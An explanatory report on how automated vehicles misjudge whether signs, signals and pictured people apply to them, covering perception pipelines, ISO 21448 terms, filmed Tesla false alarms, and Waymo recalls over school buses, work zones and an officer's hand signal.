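# How automated vehicles misread signs and road scenes that people understand from context

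## How does an automated vehicle decide to obey a sign?

Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, often together with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and software uses this data to control steering and braking. The software has to recognise traffic signs and also determine whether the vehicle must obey them. For example, when a truck carries a load of stop signs along a motorway, a person driving behind it understands that the signs are cargo and drives on. Software that treats every stop sign as an instruction to stop may brake in fast traffic, even though it has identified every sign correctly.

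That example is hypothetical, as far as anyone has documented. In the best-known real case, from 2021, a Tesla followed a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car displayed a stream of lights but never seemed to brake for them. The closest case involving stop signs comes from a list of twelve failures. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) reports that graphics resembling stop signs on the back of a truck made an automated vehicle halt in flowing traffic, but gives no date, place or manufacturer. The same list includes a truck with inactive traffic lights causing "premature stops", which does not fit Futurism's account if the two describe the same event, so the stop-sign entry deserves little weight.

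By contrast, an owner's clip in Tesla North's *Video Shows How Tesla Autopilot Handles a Moving Stop Sign* (2020), a post on a Tesla enthusiast site, shows a Tesla following a vehicle with a stop sign on its rear and not treating the sign as a real one. A single clip cannot show why. The software may have used the sign's motion or a map, or the result may have been chance.

The property at issue in all of these cases is applicability: whether a sign or signal binds this vehicle, here and now.

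### From camera image to braking

Suppose the truck is 50 metres ahead, both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, and one stop sign faces backwards from the load. In a conventional driving system the work passes along a chain of separate programs. (Designs differ between companies, and the figures below are only illustrative.)

Many times a second, the camera sends an image to a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The detector draws a box around the red octagon and attaches a class, "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later software usually ignores boxes that score below some threshold. A score of 0.97 measures how strongly the network assigns that patch of the image to the class, not the chance that the car has to stop.

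The detector also cannot require a stop sign to be on a post. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, notes that construction workers often wave stop signs and that others hang off school buses. It also describes trouble with signs half hidden behind leaves. A detector has to accept all of these signs, and one that does will also accept the sign on the truck.

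Next the system estimates where the sign is. With a single camera it can use the sign's known size:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

If a camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels and a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 30 pixels, the sign is 50 metres away. Lidar can measure the distance directly. The position of the box around the sign in the image gives the direction. The car combines this distance and direction with its own location to place the sign at a point on the ground.

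A tracker links the boxes from successive images into a single object with a position and a speed, because one image is weak evidence. It is also meant to smooth over gaps like those Karpathy's team noticed when the boxes around half-hidden signs flickered. Tracking also gives the first clue about our truck. At 100 km/h, the car would close the distance to a sign on a post from 50 metres to about 22 in one second. The sign on the truck stays 50 metres away, so it must also be moving at 100 km/h. Software can use this clue only if its developers allowed for moving signs. A tracker designed only for stationary signs might instead record a new sign every few metres along the road. That would look rather like the trail of lights on the Tesla's display, though Futurism's report does not establish the cause.

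Many systems then compare the tracked sign with a high-definition map, a detailed stored record of lanes, signs and signals. The map shows no stop sign on this stretch of motorway. Either the sign does not belong there or the map is out of date, and the developer has to decide in advance how much weight to give each source.

A stop sign at the end of a side road applies only to traffic on that road, even though drivers on the main road may also see it. The software therefore next assigns each sign to a lane and to a stopping point in that lane, using the sign's position, the direction it faces and any map data. **A conventional system decides at this step whether the sign applies to the car**, based on whether the car's own lane now has a stopping point.

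The last program in the chain plans the action. Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company, described path-planning software that interprets the information from the earlier stages and charts a path many times per second. If the sign on the truck has produced a stopping point 50 metres ahead, the planner can work out the deceleration it needs from the speed *v* and the distance *d*:

*v*² ÷ 2*d* = 27.8² ÷ 100 ≈ 7.7 m/s²

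That is close to an emergency stop. In the simplest designs, the planner receives only the stopping point, and the system has lost, several steps earlier, the information that the sign was on a truck.

Adding a simple rule to the lane-assignment step could keep the car from obeying the sign on the truck, but it would also make the car ignore other signs it should obey. If the rule were to ignore any stop sign that moves or is missing from the map, the car would drive past a road worker's hand-held sign, like the one a car correctly stops for in Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* (2020). If the rule were to ignore signs on vehicles, the car would drive past the stop arm on an American school bus, a hinged stop sign that extends while children board or leave.

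An end-to-end learned driver replaces this chain with one neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a path or direct steering and braking commands. The network learns from a large number of recorded drives. It may well have learned to ignore signs carried on trucks, if the recordings contained enough of them or of something similar. But it may have no separate step that decides whether a sign applies, and so no single place where an engineer could check or correct that decision. InsideEVs reported that Tesla's neural-network vehicle control was said to have debuted with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving beta software, so cases from before and after that change may involve quite different systems.

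### What counts as an error

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) built a simulated car that did not check whether a sign applied to it. The simulator gave the car the correct stopping regions for the ordinary stop signs on its maps. The car detected any other sign with a standard object detector and stopped at the point on its route nearest to the detection. The team then added billboards or posters with stop signs in 16 scenarios and trucks carrying a traffic light in 18. All these edge cases made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The team had written the stopping rule themselves, so the result is little evidence of how often commercial cars do this, but it shows that a car can fail this way even with correct detections and a sensible-looking rule.

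Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes semantic anomalies. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a model was trained. An ordinary example is an animal that appears nowhere in the training pictures. In a semantic anomaly, each object is familiar but the combination is unusual, such as a traffic light and a truck, or a stop sign and a billboard. They therefore attribute the problem to the system as a whole. The detector has arguably done its job, and a car should generally obey signs, so neither part is clearly at fault.

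A semantic anomaly is a kind of scene, while a context error is a wrong driving action that a vehicle takes because it misjudges what a recognised object or scene means where it is. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. The truck with the traffic lights was a semantic anomaly that, by Futurism's account, led to no visible wrong action. A car that stops on the main road for the side road's stop sign makes a context error in an ordinary scene.

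Context errors can be false alarms or misses. In a false alarm, the vehicle reacts to something that requires no reaction. For example, a Tesla went from 35 mph to a full stop for a stop sign on a billboard, in a 2021 video that Futurism described. In a miss, the vehicle fails to react to something that does require a reaction. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) pairs a depicted stop sign with a charged fire hose lying across the lane at a fire scene. A car should continue past the picture but stop for the hose. If it mistakes the hose for flat debris and drives over it, that is a miss.

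Adejumo and colleagues apply the label "anomaly" to a scene and the vehicle's action together, because the vehicle can act correctly or incorrectly in the same odd scene.

Engineers also use the terms "false alarm" and "miss" for a monitor, a separate program that watches the scene or the vehicle's behaviour and warns of a likely error. A false alarm is a warning about an ordinary scene, and a miss is a failure to warn about an anomalous one.

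### Who is watching the road

Reports of context errors involve two kinds of vehicle, and what we can conclude from a report depends on the kind. Some vehicles have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human stays responsible and must watch the road. Others, such as robotaxis, have an automated driving system, which drives without a human watching the road.

The usual scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an engineering association, devised it, and the International Organization for Standardization adopts it in its safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). At Levels 1 and 2, the driver monitors the surroundings and responds to objects and events, even when the system controls both speed and steering. From Level 3 upwards, the system does both. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 or 5 system has to handle that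 situation itself.

Most of the well-known videos show Teslas under driver assistance. The driver must be ready to take over safely at any time, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual. Another page, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, describes a beta feature that attempts to stop at all traffic lights and may stop even at green ones. A manufacturer can accept that much needless stopping only because the driver can overrule it. In a robotaxi without a driver, the software, or a remote helper where there is one, has to decide correctly.

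This makes the two kinds of evidence hard to compare. A video of a Tesla braking for a billboard is good evidence about that version of a driver-assistance product but not about robotaxis, which may have different sensors and better maps. Attentive drivers also hide some errors by taking over before anyone can see what the car would have done.

### Unsafe behaviour without a broken part

The ISO 26262 series, a long-standing standard for car makers, covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a defective sensor or a software bug. It is based on the assumption that a function is safe if everything works as intended. The stop-sign truck is a counterexample, because the camera, detector and brakes can all work as designed and the car can still stop on a motorway.

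ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers this other kind of hazard. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" of both driver assistance and automated driving systems.

A **functional insufficiency** is a weakness in the system's specification or technical capability. A **triggering condition** is the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates the weakness and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception or classification.

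In that example the system misidentifies the sign. With the truck, it identifies the sign correctly, but the terms still apply. The triggering condition is a stop sign carried on the truck, visible to the car behind. If the developers never considered signs as cargo, the insufficiency is a gap in the specification. The standard's example of such a gap is an uncommon road sign that nobody included. If they did require the car to ignore signs carried as cargo, but the software cannot tell them from posted signs, the insufficiency is in performance. Training the detector better would not fix a gap in the specification.

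The standard also separates hazardous behaviour from harm. Braking on the motorway is the hazardous behaviour, but it hurts someone only if another condition is present, such as a vehicle close behind, and nobody regains control in time. With driver assistance, regaining control depends heavily on the driver, and ISO treats driver inattention as misuse that the developer should foresee.

ISO 21448 cannot provide a complete list of triggering conditions. Under the standard, developers evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know about and, separately, the remaining risk from those they don't. For example, a truck carrying traffic lights could easily have been an unknown scenario until someone filmed one.

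## Which signs, lights and pictures have cars wrongly taken as commands?

A Tesla owner filmed that truck, and most of the other known cases also come from owners who filmed their own cars. In such videos, the dashboard screen shows what the software detected, but only a change in speed shows that the car acted on it. The truck video shows a wrong display but no visible wrong action.

| Scene | System | What the software took it for | What the car did | Evidence |
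|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King sign, 2020 | Tesla driver assistance | Stop sign | Began to slow, then carried on | Owner's video |
| Radio host's face on buses, 2020 | Tesla driver assistance | Pedestrian | Braked, according to press | Video and the host's account |
| Stop sign on a billboard, April 2021 | Tesla driver assistance | Stop sign | Stopped from 35 mph | Owner's videos |
| Unlit traffic lights on a truck, June 2021 | Tesla driver assistance | Traffic lights along the road | Kept driving | Owner's videos |
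| Low yellow moon, 2021 | Tesla driver assistance | Yellow traffic light | Unclear | Two owners' videos |
| Stop sign on a T-shirt, 2024 | Waymo automated driving system | Unknown | Stopped by day, sometimes at night | Videos by the wearer |
| Actors on a bus advert, undated | Unknown driverless vehicle | People in the road | Emergency stop | One expert's account |

### Traffic lights on a truck

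The car was a Model 3 travelling at about 80 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its owner first posted a video on Reddit that showed only the car's screen. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes traffic lights streaming out of the back of the truck ahead and flying over the Tesla. Other Reddit users speculated about the cause until the owner posted a second clip, which showed a truck carrying three traffic lights. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a blog post from the same week, notes that the display was partly right, since there were traffic lights ahead. The software had put them in the wrong place, as if they were springing up from the ground.

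Nobody has established why the car kept going. The lamps were off, so there was no red light to obey. Drivers also had to turn on Tesla's traffic-light feature by hand, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon, billboards* (2021), so the owner may have left it off. In that case, the car would not have stopped for a light of any colour, and the clip would not show whether the software could tell if a light applied to the car.

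Later accounts made the event sound more serious. Elhafsi and colleagues write that Tesla passengers "encountered disengagements" because of traffic lights on a truck. A disengagement happens when a system stops driving, either because a person takes over or because the system switches itself off. Their only source is the Futurism article, which reports no disengagement. Autopilot could have switched off outside the two clips, but there is no evidence that it did, so the contemporary account should stand.

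*Incident 533* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, attributes the error to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced product, but the press reports name Autopilot. The entry also attributes a Twitter post to the driver, although the post refers to "the author" of the video as someone else. The account that posted it was named "FSD in 6 months", which may explain the mention of Full Self-Driving. The entry's summary alleges harm to Tesla drivers, but neither of the two reports attached to it mentions any.

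Jalopnik expected that Tesla could write a special rule for this truck, which would work until a car encountered a truck that looked different. Neither Jalopnik nor Futurism reported a fix. Jalopnik also guessed that stop signs on the truck would have made the car stop in the middle of the highway, but the 2020 clip of a Tesla that kept following a vehicle with a stop sign on its rear is slight evidence against this.

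In some European countries, lorries commonly have round stickers on the back showing the top speed allowed for that vehicle, and some look much like roadside speed-limit signs. Many cars have speed assistance, which uses a camera to read speed limits and then displays the limit, warns the driver or adjusts the car's speed. Suppose such a car follows a lorry with an 80 km/h sticker on a motorway with a limit of 130. If the software reads the sticker as a road sign, it has misjudged which vehicle the limit applies to. A system that only displays the limit would then show the wrong number, while one that controls the cruising speed might slow the car by 50 km/h. This example is an inference from how the stickers look, not a recorded incident.

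### A stop sign on a billboard

The billboard case is much better evidence of a context error because the car's mistake was filmed. On 14 April 2021, Model 3 owner Andy Weedman wrote on Twitter that his car "kept slamming on the brakes" in an area with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a large stop sign printed on it. He then posted a second video that, according to Futurism, shows the car detecting the sign with Autopilot on and slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in the road.

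The car braked repeatedly in one place, so a random glitch is unlikely. But a stop sign wrongly recorded there in Tesla's map data would also have made the car stop every time, so the repetition alone does not prove that the billboard was the cause. Weedman's explanation is still more likely, because the billboard showed the sign that the car appeared to obey. He could have tested it by driving the same road after the advertiser changed the picture, but neither Futurism nor Business Insider mentions such a test.

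Weedman expected Tesla to solve the problem with more training. Futurism reported no fix and repeated Jalopnik's warning that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might start to ignore real ones.

### The moon and a Burger King sign

In two other well-known Tesla cases, the software misidentified the object. These are not strictly context errors, because those occur only when the software has identified the object correctly. However, a person would use context to avoid both mistakes.

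In 2020, soon after Tesla released its feature for traffic lights and stop signs, an owner's video showed the car mistaking a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. Business Insider reports that the car began to slow on a 40 mph road and then kept going. The software may have corrected itself as the sign grew larger in the image, but the report does not establish this.

Tesla fixed the Burger King error in a later update, according to Business Insider. It is the only one of these cases with a reported fix, and it was probably among the easier ones to fix. A detector can learn to tell a restaurant logo from a stop sign by training on more labelled pictures. That training would not help with Weedman's billboard, because the billboard did show a picture of a stop sign.

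Burger King then offered a free Whopper to any Tesla owner whose car accidentally stopped at one of its signs. This gave owners a reason to report or stage such stops, so any later reports are weaker evidence than the original video.

In 2021, a Tesla on a highway repeatedly identified a low, unusually yellow moon as a yellow traffic light, and a second owner replied with a video of the same thing. Several writers who retold the story assumed that the car braked. Business Insider was more careful, writing that "one can see why" the car might take the moon for a yellow light and apply the brakes. There is good evidence that the car displayed the moon as a traffic light, but not that it braked.

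The mistake is easier to understand from a single image. The full moon spans about half a degree of the sky. A traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres across spans the same angle when it is about 34 metres away:

0.3 ÷ tan(0.5°) ≈ 34 m

In a single frame, the moon can match a nearby yellow lamp in colour, shape and apparent size, but a series of frames shows the difference. At 70 mph, a car reaches a lamp 34 metres ahead in just over a second, and the lamp grows in the image until it passes overhead. The moon stays the same size and, on a straight road, in the same place. A driver knows it is the moon without having to measure any of this.

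Business Insider mentions owners' reports of cars that mistook the sun for a red light. The AI Incident Database lists an October 2020 case titled *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*. Both describe what the software identified, but neither establishes that a car braked.

Business Insider partly defends Tesla, suggesting that it is "arguably safer" for a car to recognise too many lights and signs than too few. But it also warns that a car that slows unexpectedly at highway speed could endanger the traffic around it, so the defence is stronger on slow roads than on fast ones.

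### A man in a stop-sign T-shirt

In 2024 Jason B. Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, had a stop sign printed on a T-shirt and wore it in front of Waymo's Jaguar I-Paces. Unlike in the Tesla clips, anyone can see what the cars did, but only Waymo can see what their software detected.

Carscoops, a car news site, reports that the car stopped when Carr came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt. Commenters objected that it might have stopped because a man seemed about to step into traffic. Carr then showed the shirt from the sidewalk, and the car still stopped. At night, it stopped in some situations but not in others. Carscoops suggests that the shirt is less convincing in the dark because it reflects less light than a real sign.

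The sidewalk trial only partly addresses the commenters' point, because a cautious car might slow or stop for anyone standing at the kerb and facing the traffic. To test for this, Carr needed to stand in the same place in a plain shirt, but Carscoops doesn't describe such a trial.

The cars stopped less reliably in the night trials, which suggests that the print mattered. Only a camera could read the print, whereas the lidar on Waymo's cars supplies its own light and can detect a person in the dark. If the cars had been stopping only for the man, darkness should have made little difference. This is weak evidence, because Carscoops does not say how many trials there were, and cameras also help to detect people.

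Even if the print did cause the stops, the cars may have behaved sensibly. Carr thinks they might have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, which Carscoops considers a very reasonable explanation. Waymo had not replied to Carscoops's request for comment. A rule to ignore stop signs on or near people would make cars drive past real road workers holding stop signs, as would a rule to ignore moving signs.

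Whether it makes sense to stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a worker whose sign applies to the car, *M* the harm expected from driving past a real worker, and *F* the harm expected from a needless stop. Stopping is then the better choice when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 1%. If a miss is only twice as harmful, as it might be on a fast road with traffic close behind, the car should stop only if *p* is above one third. These figures are illustrative, but by this reasoning a car could be right to stop for Carr's shirt on a quiet street and wrong to brake for it beside a motorway.

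I think this is a good defence of the policy, but the stop was still a false alarm. A person passing Carr would notice that there were no road works and that the sign was part of his clothing, and would put *p* close to zero. The software either lacked that information or did not use it.

How long the cars waited could show which explanation is right, but Carscoops doesn't report it. A car should stop briefly at an ordinary stop sign and then go when the way is clear. At a worker's sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign or waves the car on.

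*Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes Carr's trials as a hazard because no harm had occurred but someone could use the trick to disrupt traffic. The entry's text, which is AI-generated, also states as fact that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. The trials make that plausible but do not prove it.

### People pictured on buses

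A picture of a person can have the same effect on a car as a traffic command, because a person in the road is a reason to stop. Elhafsi and colleagues cite research in which pictures of pedestrians on billboards caused behaviour equivalent to that in the stop-sign cases. There are also two reports from real roads, both involving buses.

In September 2020, David Jones posted a YouTube video of a Tesla on Autopilot reacting to an advertisement for Ben Fordham, a Sydney radio host whose face was on the backs of the city's buses. *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham's Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian*, an article in the Australian advertising magazine B&T, states that Teslas were braking automatically for the posters. The misidentification is better supported than the braking. Fordham explained that Autopilot brakes when it detects something it classifies as a pedestrian, and that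 it had mistaken him for one, but he did not describe a particular car slowing down, and the article gives no speeds.

The second report appeared in early 2026, and some headlines linked it to Waymo. According to the report, a driverless vehicle made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-size pictures of actors on the side of a bus for people in the road. The pictures advertised *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film from 2015.

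The story comes from John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. He told it at the Science Media Centre in London, and the Telegraph and the Daily Mail reported it. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which summarises the Telegraph's report, says that no injuries were reported and does not name the operator. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian article based on the Express, places the event on a London street. It also discusses Waymo's plans for London but does not say that the car was Waymo's.

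Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline, but the article acknowledges that McDermid did not name the company or give a date for the event. It still suggests that Waymo's cars had become too cautious after criticism of how they behaved around school buses.

The dates make this unlikely. Advertisements for a film usually run around its release, so the stop probably happened in or around 2015. Google's self-driving project wasn't called Waymo until December 2016, and Guessing Headlights itself describes Waymo's cars in London in December 2025 as part of early groundwork. The criticism over school buses came about ten years after the film. The headline could be right only if a Waymo passed a London bus carrying an advertisement for a decade-old film.

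It is not known whose vehicle it was, or whether McDermid saw the stop himself or heard about it from someone involved. Research on billboards makes the event plausible, but the stop is undated and the vehicle unidentified, so it is poor evidence about the robotaxis in service today.

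## Which real signals and hazards have cars ignored or misread?

Automated vehicles have also driven past signals and hazards that did apply to them. The evidence for these misses is better than for the false alarms, most of which we know only from owners' videos. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Waymo filed five such reports about these misses between December 2025 and November 2026.

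Waymo wrote these reports, so they give its own view of the causes. They are also a poor guide to how Waymo compares with its competitors, because it runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States and so has the most chances to make mistakes.

A car can fail to obey a signal for several reasons. It may not detect the signal, or may detect it but misinterpret what it requires. It may lose track of the signal once something hides it. Or it may prioritize another goal, such as keeping out of the way, over obeying the signal.

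| Case | Recall report | Vehicles | Events Waymo reported | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Interpreting and prioritising |
| Flooded road | 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Interpreting or prioritising |
| Freeway work zones | 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Seeing or interpreting in Phoenix, unsettled in the Bay Area |
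| Closed freeway lanes | 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Probably seeing or interpreting |
| Officer's hand signal | 26E087, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Remembering |

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo without a safety operator approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the federal investigation, the car first stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and passed both the stop arm and the crossing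 control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus.

Waymo explained this kind of behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

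The features were older, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the new predictions caused it to treat the car as impeding a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed where it was.

In these cases, the car had seen the bus and begun to respond correctly, but then made two mistakes. It wrongly predicted that it needed to clear the road, which a bus loading children does not require. It also put clearing the road ahead of obeying the stop arm, which should have come first even if the car really had been in the way. In Waymo's updated software, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over remaining stationary for a school bus, presumably because the wrong prediction would have done no harm if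 the priorities had been right.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release this change ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo linked 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the fault and reported no collisions.

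### What the recall left unexplained

The Austin Independent School District said in a letter to Waymo that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, the car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News.

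Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos of these cases, in which a Waymo crossed a double yellow line at least three times.

The priority-vehicle fault can't explain all of this. Atlanta's count starts in May, which suggests that at least one car passed a bus months before the August release. According to Waymo's filing, its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which also suggests that some happened before the release. Austin alone had issued 20 citations by 1 December, while Waymo attributed 12 to the fault across all its cities.

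Violations also continued after the update. The Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026 and Atlanta nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had told KSAT in December that the update made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Even if he was right about the average, the update had not fixed everything that caused the cars to pass buses.

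### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published detailed preliminary findings on one of the later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

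The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four before the Waymo and one after it. There was no crash.

This failure differs from the one in the recall report, and the priority-vehicle feature does not appear in the NTSB's account. The car stopped, and the question it sent to the agent in Michigan shows that the software had at least identified the right interpretation as a possibility. The agent then misinterpreted the scene or misread the question, and the car acted on the answer. The system was also at fault because a single "No" from the agent could override whatever evidence the car's cameras had of flashing lights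 and two stop arms. The strength of that evidence and the reason for the agent's answer are not public. The agent may have had a poor view of the lamps, for instance, or answered too quickly.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this arrangement less than six weeks earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked the company to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria the car or a remote worker uses to decide that the car may proceed.

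The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin violations, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

### Did the school-bus update work?

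On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

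NHTSA withheld the total, according to the headline of Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but the districts' figures allow a rough estimate. Austin and Atlanta together had recorded about 25 violations when the update was complete, and 32 by late January. If NHTSA counted all of the first 25, and most of the incidents it counted came after the update, then at least 26 came after it. Only about seven of those can be in the two districts' January figures. The rest must have happened later or elsewhere, or have come to light in some other way, such as through Waymo's records.

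The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though the majority happened after it. The fault had existed for only two months before the update, while the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards and the fleet was growing, so a lower rate could still have produced more incidents. The update did not end the behaviour, however, and the case on East Oltorf Street suggests one reason, because changing the ranking of priorities does not correct a wrong answer from a remote worker.

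Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation is cited only if a camera or police officer records it.

### An officer's raised hand

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward without the officer's permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account is based on what Waymo told NHTSA, as summarised by the car news site AutoSpies (2026) and by *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

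The car had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. To stay stopped, it also had to remember that someone was controlling the intersection by hand and that the last command to its lane, to stop, applied until the officer changed it. Tiền Phong reports that, according to Waymo's analysis, the software did not adequately maintain that command while the officer was temporarily hidden.

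A hidden traffic light is easier for the software to handle than a hidden police officer. If a lorry blocks the light, a high-definition map still shows that the junction has one, so the software can detect that it is missing information. Maps don't include police officers, so once an officer is out of view, the only evidence that anyone is directing traffic is whatever the software has stored.

A tracker normally keeps an object for a short time after losing sight of it and then drops it, because otherwise the software's picture of the street would fill up with people who have long since walked away. Suppose it drops a person after two seconds. A 12-metre bus that crosses at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, hides a given point for:

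12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 s

By then the tracker has dropped the officer. If the software stored the command only as a property of the tracked person, the command has gone too. (These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo's tracker may work differently.)

The obvious repair is to store the command separately from the person who gave it. But the software then needs a rule for when the command ends, or the car will wait indefinitely if the officer leaves while its view is blocked. A sensible rule might release the car when the officer waves it on, or when it can see the whole intersection and no one is directing traffic any more. A gap in the cross traffic isn't enough, since an officer who stops one road usually means to let traffic on another go.

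Waymo linked only this crash to the fault. It began releasing a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and completed it on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

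### Freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended by Waymo on 2 July, lists all 13 events.

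The 13 events may represent only a few distinct failures, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes. With human drivers, if one misses a closure sign, the next will probably notice it.

Waymo said its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs. That could mean that the detector missed the signs, or that the software detected them but did not connect them with the ramp ahead. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves open whether the cars recognised that the lane was closed.

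In principle, a car could drive into a construction zone to avoid another hazard. A planner typically compares several possible paths and assigns each one a penalty. Suppose the open lanes are merging and a lorry is moving in from the side. The planner might assign a penalty of 10 to staying beside the lorry and 4 to crossing a line of cones into a lane that is empty for the next hundred metres, so it would select the closed lane. The penalty for crossing the cones would have to be much higher for the car to treat them as a prohibition.

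The account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, fits this explanation. He said that the Waymo "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). But the car could equally have behaved this way because its software had not recognised the construction zone and could not interpret the lanes.

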